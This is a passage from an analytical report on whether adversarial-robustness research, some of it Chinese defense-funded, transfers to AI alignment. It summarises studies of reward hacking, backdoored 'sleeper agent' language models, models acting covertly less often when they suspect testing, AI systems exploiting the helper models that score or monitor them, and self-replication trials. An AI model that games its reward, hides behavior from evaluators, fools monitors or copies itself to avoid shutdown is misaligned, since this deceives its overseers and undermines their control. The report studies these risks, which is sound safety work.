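This radius is a total distance across all the pixels, unlike the per-pixel limit in the linear example. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change a thousand pixel values by 8 out of 255 each. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was provably correct on 49 percent of ImageNet images for distances up to 0.5, and another version was provably correct on only 12 percent for distances up to 3. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by just 4/255 amounts to a distance of about 6, so these guarantees covered only very slight changes.

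Smoothing is slow because the classifier must label many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one run, and its guarantee is certain. Its designers set a limit, called the Lipschitz constant $L$, on how quickly its scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score exceeds the runner-up by $g$, no input change smaller than $g/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can alter the answer. For example, if $L = 1$ and $g = 0.7$, the guarantee covers changes smaller than about 0.5.

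The limit also restricts what the network can learn, and for years these networks typically had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to between 1 and 2 billion, which improved provable accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points at a distance of 1.

However, Hu and colleagues had to leave out attention, a central component of most current language models, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that certification can cover the part of a multimodal model that processes images, but that guarantees for the whole system, including how it generates text and follows instructions, remain difficult.

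A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model confidently gives the wrong label, the certificate guarantees only that it will keep giving that label.

### Finding backdoors

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data or by controlling the training itself. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor because they don't include the trigger that activates it.

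Defenders can counter a backdoor at several points. Before training, they can search the data for suspicious examples, for instance by checking whether some images labeled "truck" produce unusual activity inside a network. During training, they can try to stop the model from learning the link between trigger and label. After training, they can look for a pattern that acts as a trigger, remove the parts of the network that respond to it, or train the model further on clean data. Once the model is in use, they can screen its inputs.

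Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built *BackdoorBench*, a common test of these methods. In their view, each new attack or defense was soon countered, while researchers compared new methods with only a few older ones. Their software includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses. They ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses on four image datasets and four types of network, varying the share of tampered training examples from 0.1 to 10 percent, and got 11,492 results.

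Most defenses weakened the backdoors without much loss of ordinary accuracy. They easily removed BadNets, a basic early attack, but Blended, another old attack, survived most of them. Many defenses did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, than on the three simpler datasets.

Defenses that retrain a model on a small clean sample sometimes worked better when attackers had tampered with 10 percent of the training data than when they had tampered with 5 percent. Wu and colleagues traced one such case to how well the model already fitted the clean sample. With 5 percent tampering, the model was 99 percent accurate on that sample, so retraining changed it little. With 10 percent tampering, it was 92 percent accurate, and retraining changed it enough to disrupt the backdoor.

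Only two of the 32 defenses are designed to detect whether a finished model contains a backdoor. The rest mainly find tampered data or repair a model that the defender already suspects, partly because the benchmark concentrates on removal. The tests used only image classifiers, so they can't show how well these methods would find hidden behavior in a current language model.

### Why a military cares

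Militaries increasingly rely on software to interpret the camera and radar data they use to find targets. Making that software miss a vehicle is a new form of camouflage, so anyone who depends on the software has a reason to want defenses against it. The results of the robustness papers discussed here can be useful for both purposes even if the papers don't mention weapons. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used a simulator made for research on self-driving cars.

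Some research is closer to military needs, such as the attack on radar images of tanks. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) describes an attack that uses the context around a target against software that finds objects from the air.

Transfer matters especially in war because an army will rarely have a copy of its enemy's recognition software. Transfer also means a military can't safely rely on keeping its own software secret. But the Beihang results suggest that this kind of camouflage would be unreliable, since the pattern that badly disrupted three detectors had little effect on YOLO-v5.

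Backdoors are a risk for any military that buys models or data from outside. The PLA has many AI suppliers, and any of them, or someone who tampered with a supplier's data, could plant a trigger that makes a model miss a certain vehicle. A military buyer would therefore want tests that work on a finished model, but few of the defenses in BackdoorBench provide them.

Much of the measured progress on defenses concerns tiny changes to image files. An enemy would need access to the data between the camera and the classifier to make such changes. Paint, decals and radar reflectors alter the object itself, often changing pixels by far more than 8/255. Neither adversarial training nor a certificate for tiny changes guarantees protection against them.

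## Do the methods carry over to alignment?

The argument that Chinese defense funding builds alignment capacity depends on the assumption that robustness research skills apply to aligning frontier models. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by using adversarial training and certified defenses on language models. The methods work best where an alignment problem resembles classification, with a definite right answer and a known kind of error. They work less well when a model may be hiding something, and they can't determine what goals a system should have.

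### Reward models

People can't rate every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, on a sample of human choices between pairs of answers. The reward model can then score any answer, and developers use these scores to train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

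Reward models make mistakes, and training tends to lead the chatbot to exploit them. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the human sample, the reward model may score every long answer highly, and the chatbot will become long-winded. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. It closely resembles an adversarial attack, except that ordinary training uncovers the errors without a hostile person.

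Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimizing a language model too far against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used that model's choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a language model against these. At first both the smaller model's score and the true reward rose. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the true reward fell.

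The simplest way to optimize is "best-of-n", in which a language model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest score. For this method the true reward followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the model's behavior has moved from the starting model. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the scorer's errors pull it down. If $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d$ = 5 and returns to zero when $d$ = 10. These round numbers show the shape of the curve but lie outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers, their largest test, gives a $d$ of only about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take roughly 200 billion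 answers to each question.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Its curve was $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with different constants. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward would peak when $d$ is about 2.7 and fall to zero when $d$ is about 7.4.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Their formula also suggests that developers can delay the decline by retraining the reward model on fresh ratings. Covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward, if the constants don't change between rounds. But Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

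*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sorts most existing remedies into those that make the reward model more robust and those that limit how much training can change the chatbot. Robustness research is mainly relevant to the first group.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) is a direct example of carry-over. It adapts randomized smoothing, the certified defense that Cohen and colleagues developed for image classifiers. In the kind of training it studies, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and software makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A scoring error therefore does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average.

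For each answer, Ono and colleagues calculated how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before the answer crossed the average. They called this distance the certified radius, $\Delta$, and multiplied the answer's influence on training by

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of error they wanted to guard against. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, an answer with a radius of 1 keeps 80 percent of its influence, and one with a radius of 0.2 has none. Below that, the influence becomes negative, so training treats the answer as if it were on the other side of the average.

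The method helped most when a model with 1 billion parameters wrote summaries. A larger reward model rated its summaries above human-written ones 60 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent after standard training. The method had the highest score in four of the other five settings, but its advantage was smaller for larger models. With 3 billion parameters, the summary figures were 91 percent with the method and 90 percent with standard training. The method still needed the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very small, the true reward collapsed with or without their method.

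Adversarial training carries over too. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) treat the chatbot in training as an adversary of its reward model. They trained reward models on altered text, including misspellings, swapped words and irrelevant inserted sentences, and on small changes to the numbers that represent each word. They then used these models to train chatbots with 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, another language model preferred the resulting chatbot's answers 46.5 percent of the time and those of a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model 42.5 percent of the time, with the rest tied. The improvement was small but statistically significant.

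In their tests, adversarial training also showed a familiar weakness. Training against one kind of change often did not protect against another. The combined training cut the success rate of one type of attack on reward models from 95 to 65 percent, but lowered another's only from 99 to 97 percent.

A more robust reward model can't be the whole solution, because over-optimization also occurs in some newer methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the logarithmic curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Human preference data contain gaps and accidental patterns, and a model can overfit to them even when there is no separate reward model to attack.

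### Backdoors and hidden behavior

Alignment researchers worry that a model could behave well during testing and badly afterward. Planting backdoors lets them study this under controlled conditions, because they know the hidden behavior in advance. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior.

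Adversarial training could even make the problem worse. Testers found prompts that caused bad behavior without the real trigger, and the researchers trained the model to behave well on those prompts. This could teach the model to recognize the trigger more precisely, so that it would behave well for the testers but still misbehave when the trigger appeared. A developer who saw only the test results would think the training had worked.

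Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had more success by searching for damaging changes to the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Ordinary adversarial training searches for damaging changes to the input instead. Their search pushes the activations toward harmful behavior, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite the push, so nobody needs to know the trigger.

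They tested the method on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. When the trigger was present, one model scored −10.1. Ordinary training to prefer harmless answers raised the score to −4.3, and adding the attacks on activations raised it to 2.5. Without the trigger, the repaired model scored about 4. The new method did much better than ordinary training on all five models and had little effect on their general knowledge.

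The evidence isn't strong enough to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised. Sheshadri's team tested the method on other models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly what the backdoors did, so they could push the activations in the right direction. Developers who worry about a model's unknown intentions may not have that information.

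Another of their experiments suggests that training can suppress an ability without removing it. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then briefly retrained them on only two examples of the forgotten material. After earlier forgetting methods, this retraining recovered about 75 percent of the lost test score. After latent adversarial training, it still recovered about 60 percent.

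A different approach is to detect the bad behavior instead of removing it. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that a very simple classifier, reading only a model's activations, could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. It cautioned that deception that arises naturally may be harder to detect than a planted backdoor. Robustness research gives another reason for caution. Researchers once used similar detectors to catch altered images, but later attacks defeated them, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025).

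### Covert behavior without a backdoor

A model may also act covertly when nobody has planted the behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting.

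The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In further experiments, they acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing tests.

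The training method in this study draws little from robustness research, because it didn't involve searching for the worst input. The study is more like how robustness researchers test defenses, since they have also learned to distrust good scores.

Their usual remedy, a stronger search for bad inputs, may be less useful. Unlike an image classifier, a language model may detect that a constructed situation looks artificial. A stronger search could produce even stranger situations that are easier to recognize as tests. *Sleeper Agents* shows a similar danger in training.

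### The case that alignment needs robustness

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the problem extends far beyond reward models. Most proposals for aligning an advanced AI system use other AI systems as helpers, which may score its answers, check its work or inspect its internal workings. If the main system can exploit errors in the helpers, they will approve a system that isn't aligned.

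The risk depends on how a developer uses the helper. Gleave and colleagues consider it high when the helper's scores directly train the main system, because training then rewards anything that fools the helper. They consider it low to medium for a tool that only inspects a finished system. In practice, a developer is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed inspection and will probably adjust the training and inspect again. Each round gives the main system another chance to pass without being safe.

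Greater capability may not protect AI systems from adversarial attacks. "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The program won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though its training used less than 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. This is stronger evidence than another attack on an image classifier would be, because a Go program is designed to withstand an opponent. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result may not carry over to general-purpose systems.

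In 2023, Gleave and colleagues estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve robustness before "transformative" AI, meaning AI with enormous effects on society. They estimated a 45 percent chance that it would be solved afterward and a 35 percent chance that it never would be. The estimates are subjective, and the group used "solved" to mean only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

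### The case that pixel attacks are too remote

Critics doubt that the usual kind of robustness research has much to do with advanced AI. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collect several of their arguments, without endorsing them:

- A superintelligent system wouldn't fall for tiny changes to an image, so progress in AI will solve the problem.
- A robust model is simply a better model, and companies will pay for that anyway.
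- Defending against malicious people is a distraction, because an AI system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it.

The KataGo result weakens the first argument, and the second depends on evidence about whether better models are more robust. The third is not a reply to Gleave and colleagues, because in their account the pressure on the helper comes from the main system and its training, so it exists even if everyone involved has good intentions.

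The critics have a stronger point about the research itself, and Gleave and colleagues partly agree with them. They call image classification "a poor proxy" for advanced AI and describe tiny pixel changes as a limited threat model. They also note that most adversarial examples look like incompetence, which doesn't make current systems seem very dangerous. And alignment may require less than full robustness. If stickers on a road sign make a self-driving car circle the block, its owner can tolerate the flaw as long as the car never crashes.

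Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on adversarial attacks, takes a similar view in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example is a faintly altered photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He says the image isn't a real threat but reveals a fundamental weakness in machine learning models, that an adversary can easily make them fail.

The two sides therefore disagree less about pixel attacks than about what those attacks imply for alignment. A decade of failed defenses would be a useful warning to anyone who plans to rely on a learned scorer, but giving that warning doesn't require more new attacks on image classifiers. Gleave and colleagues themselves describe robustness as a crowded field with modest progress. They are more enthusiastic about "fault-tolerant" alignment, which aims to keep a system safe even when some of its parts are vulnerable.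 Developers could, for example, isolate the main system from its helpers, or use several different kinds of helpers and take a warning from any of them seriously.

In their work on attacks, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua showed that images that fool one network often fool others, and the same could be true of inputs that fool a helper. If so, five similar helpers might offer little more protection than one, and keeping a helper's design secret might not protect it. Researchers who understand this transfer could help developers choose helpers that are unlikely to fail together. A better camouflage pattern for a vehicle seems less useful to alignment researchers.

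### Why language models are harder

To carry over, robustness methods must also still work on the systems that matter. Rando and colleagues, experienced robustness researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, are pessimistic. They argue that the field progressed slowly even on simple problems, and that the problems it has taken on with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

In the standard image problem, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the attack succeeds if the model mislabels the image. Chatbots have no equivalent limit or test of success, because an attacker can type anything and "harmful" has no formal definition. Some attackers can also retrain the chatbot, which would be too easy to make sense as an attack on a classifier.

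Without these definitions, the best tools don't work as intended, because adversarial training needs a way to search for the worst input and a certificate needs a limit on what the attacker can do. Software finds the worst changes to images better than people can, but people still found the strongest attacks on language models when Rando and colleagues were writing, partly because text is made of separate words that software can't adjust by tiny amounts. Developers often train models on known attacks and hope the protection extends to new ones.

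Measurement is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be successfully attacked itself. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so one team may be unable to repeat another's test. For backdoors, a proper experiment would compare a model trained on tampered data with one trained on clean data, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. BackdoorBench could run more than 11,000 tests because it used small image classifiers.

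Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. One is that the old problems were artificial, so the new difficulty is a sign that researchers are now working on real security. Another is that some tasks have become simpler, because a classifier must label every image correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers, such as instructions for making explosives, whatever the prompt. A third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that average protection may have improved, but they see little improvement in the worst case, which matters most if a single failure could be catastrophic.

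They recommend that scientific work focus on smaller, precisely defined problems. Reward models fit this advice well. Tamber and colleagues chose to study models that score text because their failures are easy to check. A model fails if it scores an answer that people rejected above the one they chose. This helps explain why robustness methods have carried over to reward models more easily than to chatbots.

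### What robustness scores measure

If a Chinese laboratory reports that its models have become more robust, the improvement might come from better robustness methods or only from a more capable model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes robustness as a kind of progress separate from ordinary performance. Ren and colleagues tested this idea, and their results depended heavily on the benchmark.

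The researchers combined 26 chatbots' results on 12 general benchmarks into a single capability score for each chatbot, then compared the ranking by that score with the rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and one near zero would mean that they were unrelated. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low. For image classifiers, they used ordinary accuracy instead of the capability score.

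| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (language questions chosen to fool older models) | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with altered text) | 65.5% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) | 97.9% |
| Three sets of attacks on chatbots' safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Small pixel changes computed for each image classifier | −41.8% |

The first three benchmarks use a fixed set of difficult examples, and more capable models score higher on them. A laboratory could therefore raise its scores just by training a larger model, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Against active attacks, however, more capable chatbots did somewhat worse, if anything, and the more accurate of the robust image classifiers withstood fewer pixel changes.

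This is evidence against the view that progress in AI will solve robustness without special effort. It also means that classical robustness research, which uses attacks designed for each model, studies a property that ordinary progress doesn't provide. But the chatbots in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across models doesn't show that making a particular model larger would make it less robust. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark relevant to catastrophe.

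Common measures of alignment had a similar problem. MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 79 percent correlation with capability. Testing whether robustness work improves alignment would therefore require better measures of alignment.

### Goals and stronger systems

Robustness researchers take the right answer as given. When they attack an image classifier, everyone agrees that a picture of a truck should be labeled "truck". In alignment, people often disagree about what an AI system should do, or can't express what they want precisely enough to train a system on it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a 2021 research agenda that lists alignment separately from robustness and describes human values as difficult to specify.

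Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human ratings learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, which fooled the raters. A perfectly robust reward model would have reproduced the raters' mistake, much as a certified classifier can be guaranteed to keep giving the wrong label. The study by Gao and colleagues leaves out this kind of error because it treats the large reward model's scores as the truth.

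Supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisors combines both difficulties. Researchers hope to use AI helpers to point out errors people would miss, an approach called scalable oversight. Robustness methods can make these helpers harder to fool, and Gleave and colleagues consider this robustness essential. But adversarial training needs correct labels, and in this case people may not know the correct answers. Gleave and colleagues also warn that scalable oversight can't protect against situations that fool both the person and the helper.

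Progress on this problem is also hard to measure. Ren and colleagues found that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets often used in scalable oversight research, had correlations of 78 and 89 percent with capability. A method that raises these scores may only be making the model better at answering questions.

### Problem by problem

No study appears to compare how well robustness methods carry over to different alignment problems, so the ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above.

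| Alignment problem | Do robustness methods apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model from exploiting its reward model | Directly | Smoothing and adversarial training both reduced reward hacking, but mostly in small models and alongside other limits |
| Making safeguards hold against hostile prompts | Directly, without guarantees | Adversarial training helps, but attackers can type anything, and "harmful" has no exact definition |
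| Removing planted backdoors | In part | Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded without the trigger, but knew roughly what the backdoors did |
| Stopping covert behavior that nobody planted | In part, mainly in testing | Models may recognize tests, and a stronger search for bad inputs may not solve this |
| Building monitors and inspection tools that are hard to fool | In part | Work on transfer can show which tools might fail together, but few defenses have withstood determined attacks |
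| Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | In part | The methods can strengthen an AI helper but can't supply correct answers that people don't know |
| Specifying the right goals | Not at all | The methods assume that someone has already defined the right answer |

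## Do the researchers carry over?

Anyone can use a published robustness method, but a researcher's skills help alignment only if the researcher works on it. China's output of frontier safety research has grown quickly since 2023, and some of the researchers behind it used to study how to fool image classifiers. One such group, at Tsinghua University, had defense funding. But robustness researchers seem to have moved mostly to problems close to their old ones, and it is hard to tell how much the defense funding affected their choices.

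### Counting papers and groups

For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found an average of nearly 15 a month in the last six months of that period, up from 6 a month in the previous seven. Alignment was the most common topic. Concordia AI wrote that robustness work "remains strong", but few papers tried to explain how frontier models work internally.

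To find the groups behind the papers, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each, because the researchers who guide a project are usually listed last. It counted a group as "key" if at least one member was among those names on three or more papers. Because the rule counts papers per person, it leaves out a group whose three professors each guided two papers.

Eleven groups qualified. Concordia AI had listed 13 in October 2023, when its bar was much lower. It then dropped five that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

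At least ten of the 11 were not among the robustness and security groups discussed below. They included language-processing groups at Fudan and Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft Research Asia, ByteDance's Responsible AI team and an alignment group at Peking University. This suggests that robustness research was not the main route into frontier safety. However, Concordia AI did not count papers on smaller models, which weakens the evidence because it leaves out groups that still worked mostly on image classifiers.

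Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on July 14, 2026. It counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It also identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab coauthored about one paper in ten.

That is an increase of nearly 60 percent in ten months, but it compares only two individual months, and output can spike near conference deadlines. The totals also don't separate alignment from robustness, so some of the growth could come from research on familiar attacks against newer models. EconoTimes adds that the figures measure published research, not funding or full-time jobs. Many defense grants go to universities, but that doesn't show that any of these 20 groups received one.

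### Tsinghua: from image attacks to safer reasoning

Zhu Jun, Su Hang and Dong Yinpeng at Tsinghua are the best-documented case of robustness researchers who had defense funding and later worked on alignment. Two 2019 papers from their group acknowledge a grant labeled "DITD Program JCKY2017204B064". The initials match "Defense Industrial Technology Development", the label on the gravimeter paper's grant, and both grant numbers begin with JCKY. These matches support a strong inference that DITD has the same meaning here, so the two 2019 papers count as defense-funded.

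One of them, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), extended the group's earlier work on attacks that carry over to unknown models. An altered image often depends too closely on the exact regions that one network looks at, and defended networks tend to look at different regions. The group therefore searched for changes that would still work if the image moved by a few pixels. Computing the best change for every shifted copy would be slow, but smoothing the attack has nearly the same effect:

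$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * g)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The gradient $g$ shows how changing each pixel value would affect the model's error. $W * g$ replaces each number in the gradient with a weighted average of the numbers around it, and "sign" keeps only the direction of the change, up or down.

The group used four ordinary networks to make altered versions of 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. It then tested them on eight defended systems. The group did not use any knowledge of the defenses. The best earlier attack in the comparison fooled these systems 62 percent of the time on average, and smoothing raised the figure to 82 percent.

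The other defense-funded paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), describes a defense that trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading their wrong guesses over different labels. An image altered to fool one network is then less likely to fool the rest. In a test on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 percent of the pixel range, three networks trained this way classified 30 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 7 percent for three networks with ordinary training. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100.

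This second paper addresses how to choose AI helpers that won't all fail together, a problem alignment researchers also have. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke its defense with an attack designed for it, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The people who built the defense presumably learned something from that, which the grant count doesn't measure.

Both 2019 papers list the same other funders, including a national research program, the NSFC, the city of Beijing, NVIDIA, Siemens and Intel. Two of the group's 2020 papers, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* and *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, list no JCKY grant. Su and Zhu had support from JP Morgan's program for university faculty for the second paper. So the defense grant was one of many funding sources, and the group did similar work without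 it.

The move to language models took several years. A short biography in *The art of defense* (2021) lists adversarial robustness as Dong's main interest. In 2023 all three men were still working on image classifiers, and they coauthored a benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Their coauthors came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, and Zhu and Dong also had posts at RealAI. By then the group was also attacking chatbots. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes one of its attacks, which used a team of chatbots to probe systems made up of several AI agents.

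In 2025, members of the group published work on making models safer. *STAIR*, by Zhang Yichi, Dong, Zhu and colleagues, trains a language model to reason about the risks of a request before answering it. *RealSafe-R1*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, applies a related idea to versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers trained these versions on about 15,000 examples of safety-aware reasoning, aiming to make them refuse harmful requests without weakening their reasoning. Su, Dong and Zhu also worked on a third project on correcting unsafe steps while a model is reasoning.

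The shared authors include more than senior researchers added to other people's papers. Yang Xiao, for example, coauthored both the 2023 classifier benchmark and *STAIR*. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) cites *STAIR* and *RealSafe-R1*, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) cites all three projects. Citations are weak evidence of influence, but they show that the papers reached other safety researchers working on the same problem.

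The training methods are alignment methods, and they change what a model tends to do. But they mostly address misuse, where a person asks for something harmful. They don't test whether a model has goals of its own or hides what it is doing. Researchers who spent years designing attacks know how a hostile user thinks, which prepares them well to work on refusals but helps less with a model that is deceptive when nobody is attacking it.

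SASTIND's 2018 call offered grants of two to three years, and if the "2017" in the Tsinghua grant number is the year of the award, the money had probably run out by about 2020. The group moved into safety training roughly five years later. The record contains no evidence that the grant paid for that move, and the grant evidently didn't prevent it.

### Other attack and security groups

Liu Xianglong and Liu Aishan at Beihang University have moved less far. Their early work included printed patches that fool image classifiers, including one for automatic checkouts, and the camouflage pattern tested on a toy car. They also worked on defenses, including one meant to withstand several kinds of pixel change at once.

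In 2024 they and their colleagues published *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*. Developers can give a language model a few worked examples and ask it to write the code that controls a robot or a car. The paper shows that an attacker who tampers with some of those examples can make the model write code that looks sound but contains a hidden defect, which takes effect when the machine encounters a certain trigger in its surroundings.

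This is a backdoor attack on a newer kind of system. Studying it could help people check AI-written code for hidden flaws, which also interests alignment researchers. But an outsider plants the flaw, and the model isn't hiding it to serve a goal of its own. It is unclear who paid for the Beihang work, and the university's ties to the defense industry aren't enough to tell.

Ma Xingjun and Jiang Yu-Gang at Fudan University moved into a wider range of topics but kept much the same perspective. In 2020 they and their colleagues published a backdoor attack on software that recognizes actions in video. Their 2025 survey, *Safety at Scale*, covers language models, image generators and AI agents, but is still organized largely by type of attack, such as tampering with training data or tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Ma trained at the University of Melbourne and did some early robustness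 research there, so Chinese funders of any kind deserve only part of the credit for his skills.

Another Fudan group, Yang Min's, studies the security of software and computer systems. In 2024 it took up one of the central worries about loss of control by testing whether AI models can copy themselves. A model that can start new copies of itself on other machines would be harder to shut down.

Pan, Dai, Fan and Yang reported the first results in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They connected two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let the models run commands on a computer, then told them to replicate themselves. A trial succeeded only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. In 2025, the group tested 32 AI systems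 and found that 11 could replicate themselves.

The results are less alarming than the first paper's title suggests. Both models were already stored on a machine they could control, so they mainly had to copy some files, install the right software and fix whatever went wrong. The experiment shows that the models could do this when asked, but not that they would try without being asked or that they could steal a closely guarded model from a company's servers.

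This research tests for a dangerous ability and does not try to align a model. It is still useful safety research, and a developer could use the same kind of test to decide when a model needs tighter controls. The work suits people from systems security, who know how to isolate a program and check what it has actually done.

### Reaching alignment by another route

Yang Yaodong at Peking University came to alignment from reinforcement learning, where he specialized in settings in which several programs learn at once and affect one another. The two fields overlap because chatbot developers also rely on reinforcement learning.

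His group soon worked on that training directly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one scorer for how helpful an answer is and another for how harmful it is, so that a chatbot can't make up for a dangerous answer by being useful. *The State of AI Safety in China* also notes his work on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a smaller model learns to improve a larger one's answers. This is an early attempt to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, a problem robustness methods can only partly address.

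This comparison of research backgrounds can't isolate the effect of defense money, because the funding of Yang's early work is not established here either. In the table, too, "not established" means that a group may or may not have had defense money.

| Group | Early topic | Defense money | Later work | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Su and Dong (Tsinghua) | Attacks on image classifiers and defenses for them | A grant on two 2019 papers | Teaching models to reason about harmful requests | Alignment methods, mainly against misuse |
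| Liu and Liu (Beihang) | Patches, camouflage and some defenses | Not established | Hidden defects in code that controls machines | Attacks on newer systems |
| Ma and Jiang (Fudan) | Backdoors in video recognition | Not established | Survey of attacks and defenses for large models | Mostly robustness and misuse |
| Yang Min (Fudan) | Software and systems security | Not established | Tests of self-replication | Tests for loss of control |
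| Yang Yaodong (Peking) | Reinforcement learning | Not established | Preference training and correcting stronger models | Alignment |

Five groups are too few to estimate how often researchers carry over. These groups are also prominent, which probably makes carry-over look more common than it is, because people who track AI safety would be unlikely to notice a robustness group that never took up large models. Senior researchers' papers also don't show what became of most of their students. Some may work on alignment at companies without publishing, and others may have left research.

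Even so, the four groups that began in robustness or security all moved toward problems involving an attacker or a dangerous ability, which fits the skills they already had. This focus may also leave a gap, since Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving in frontier models while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia AI measured models, not researchers' careers, so its result doesn't show that the groups' choice of topics caused the gap.

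### What would have happened anyway

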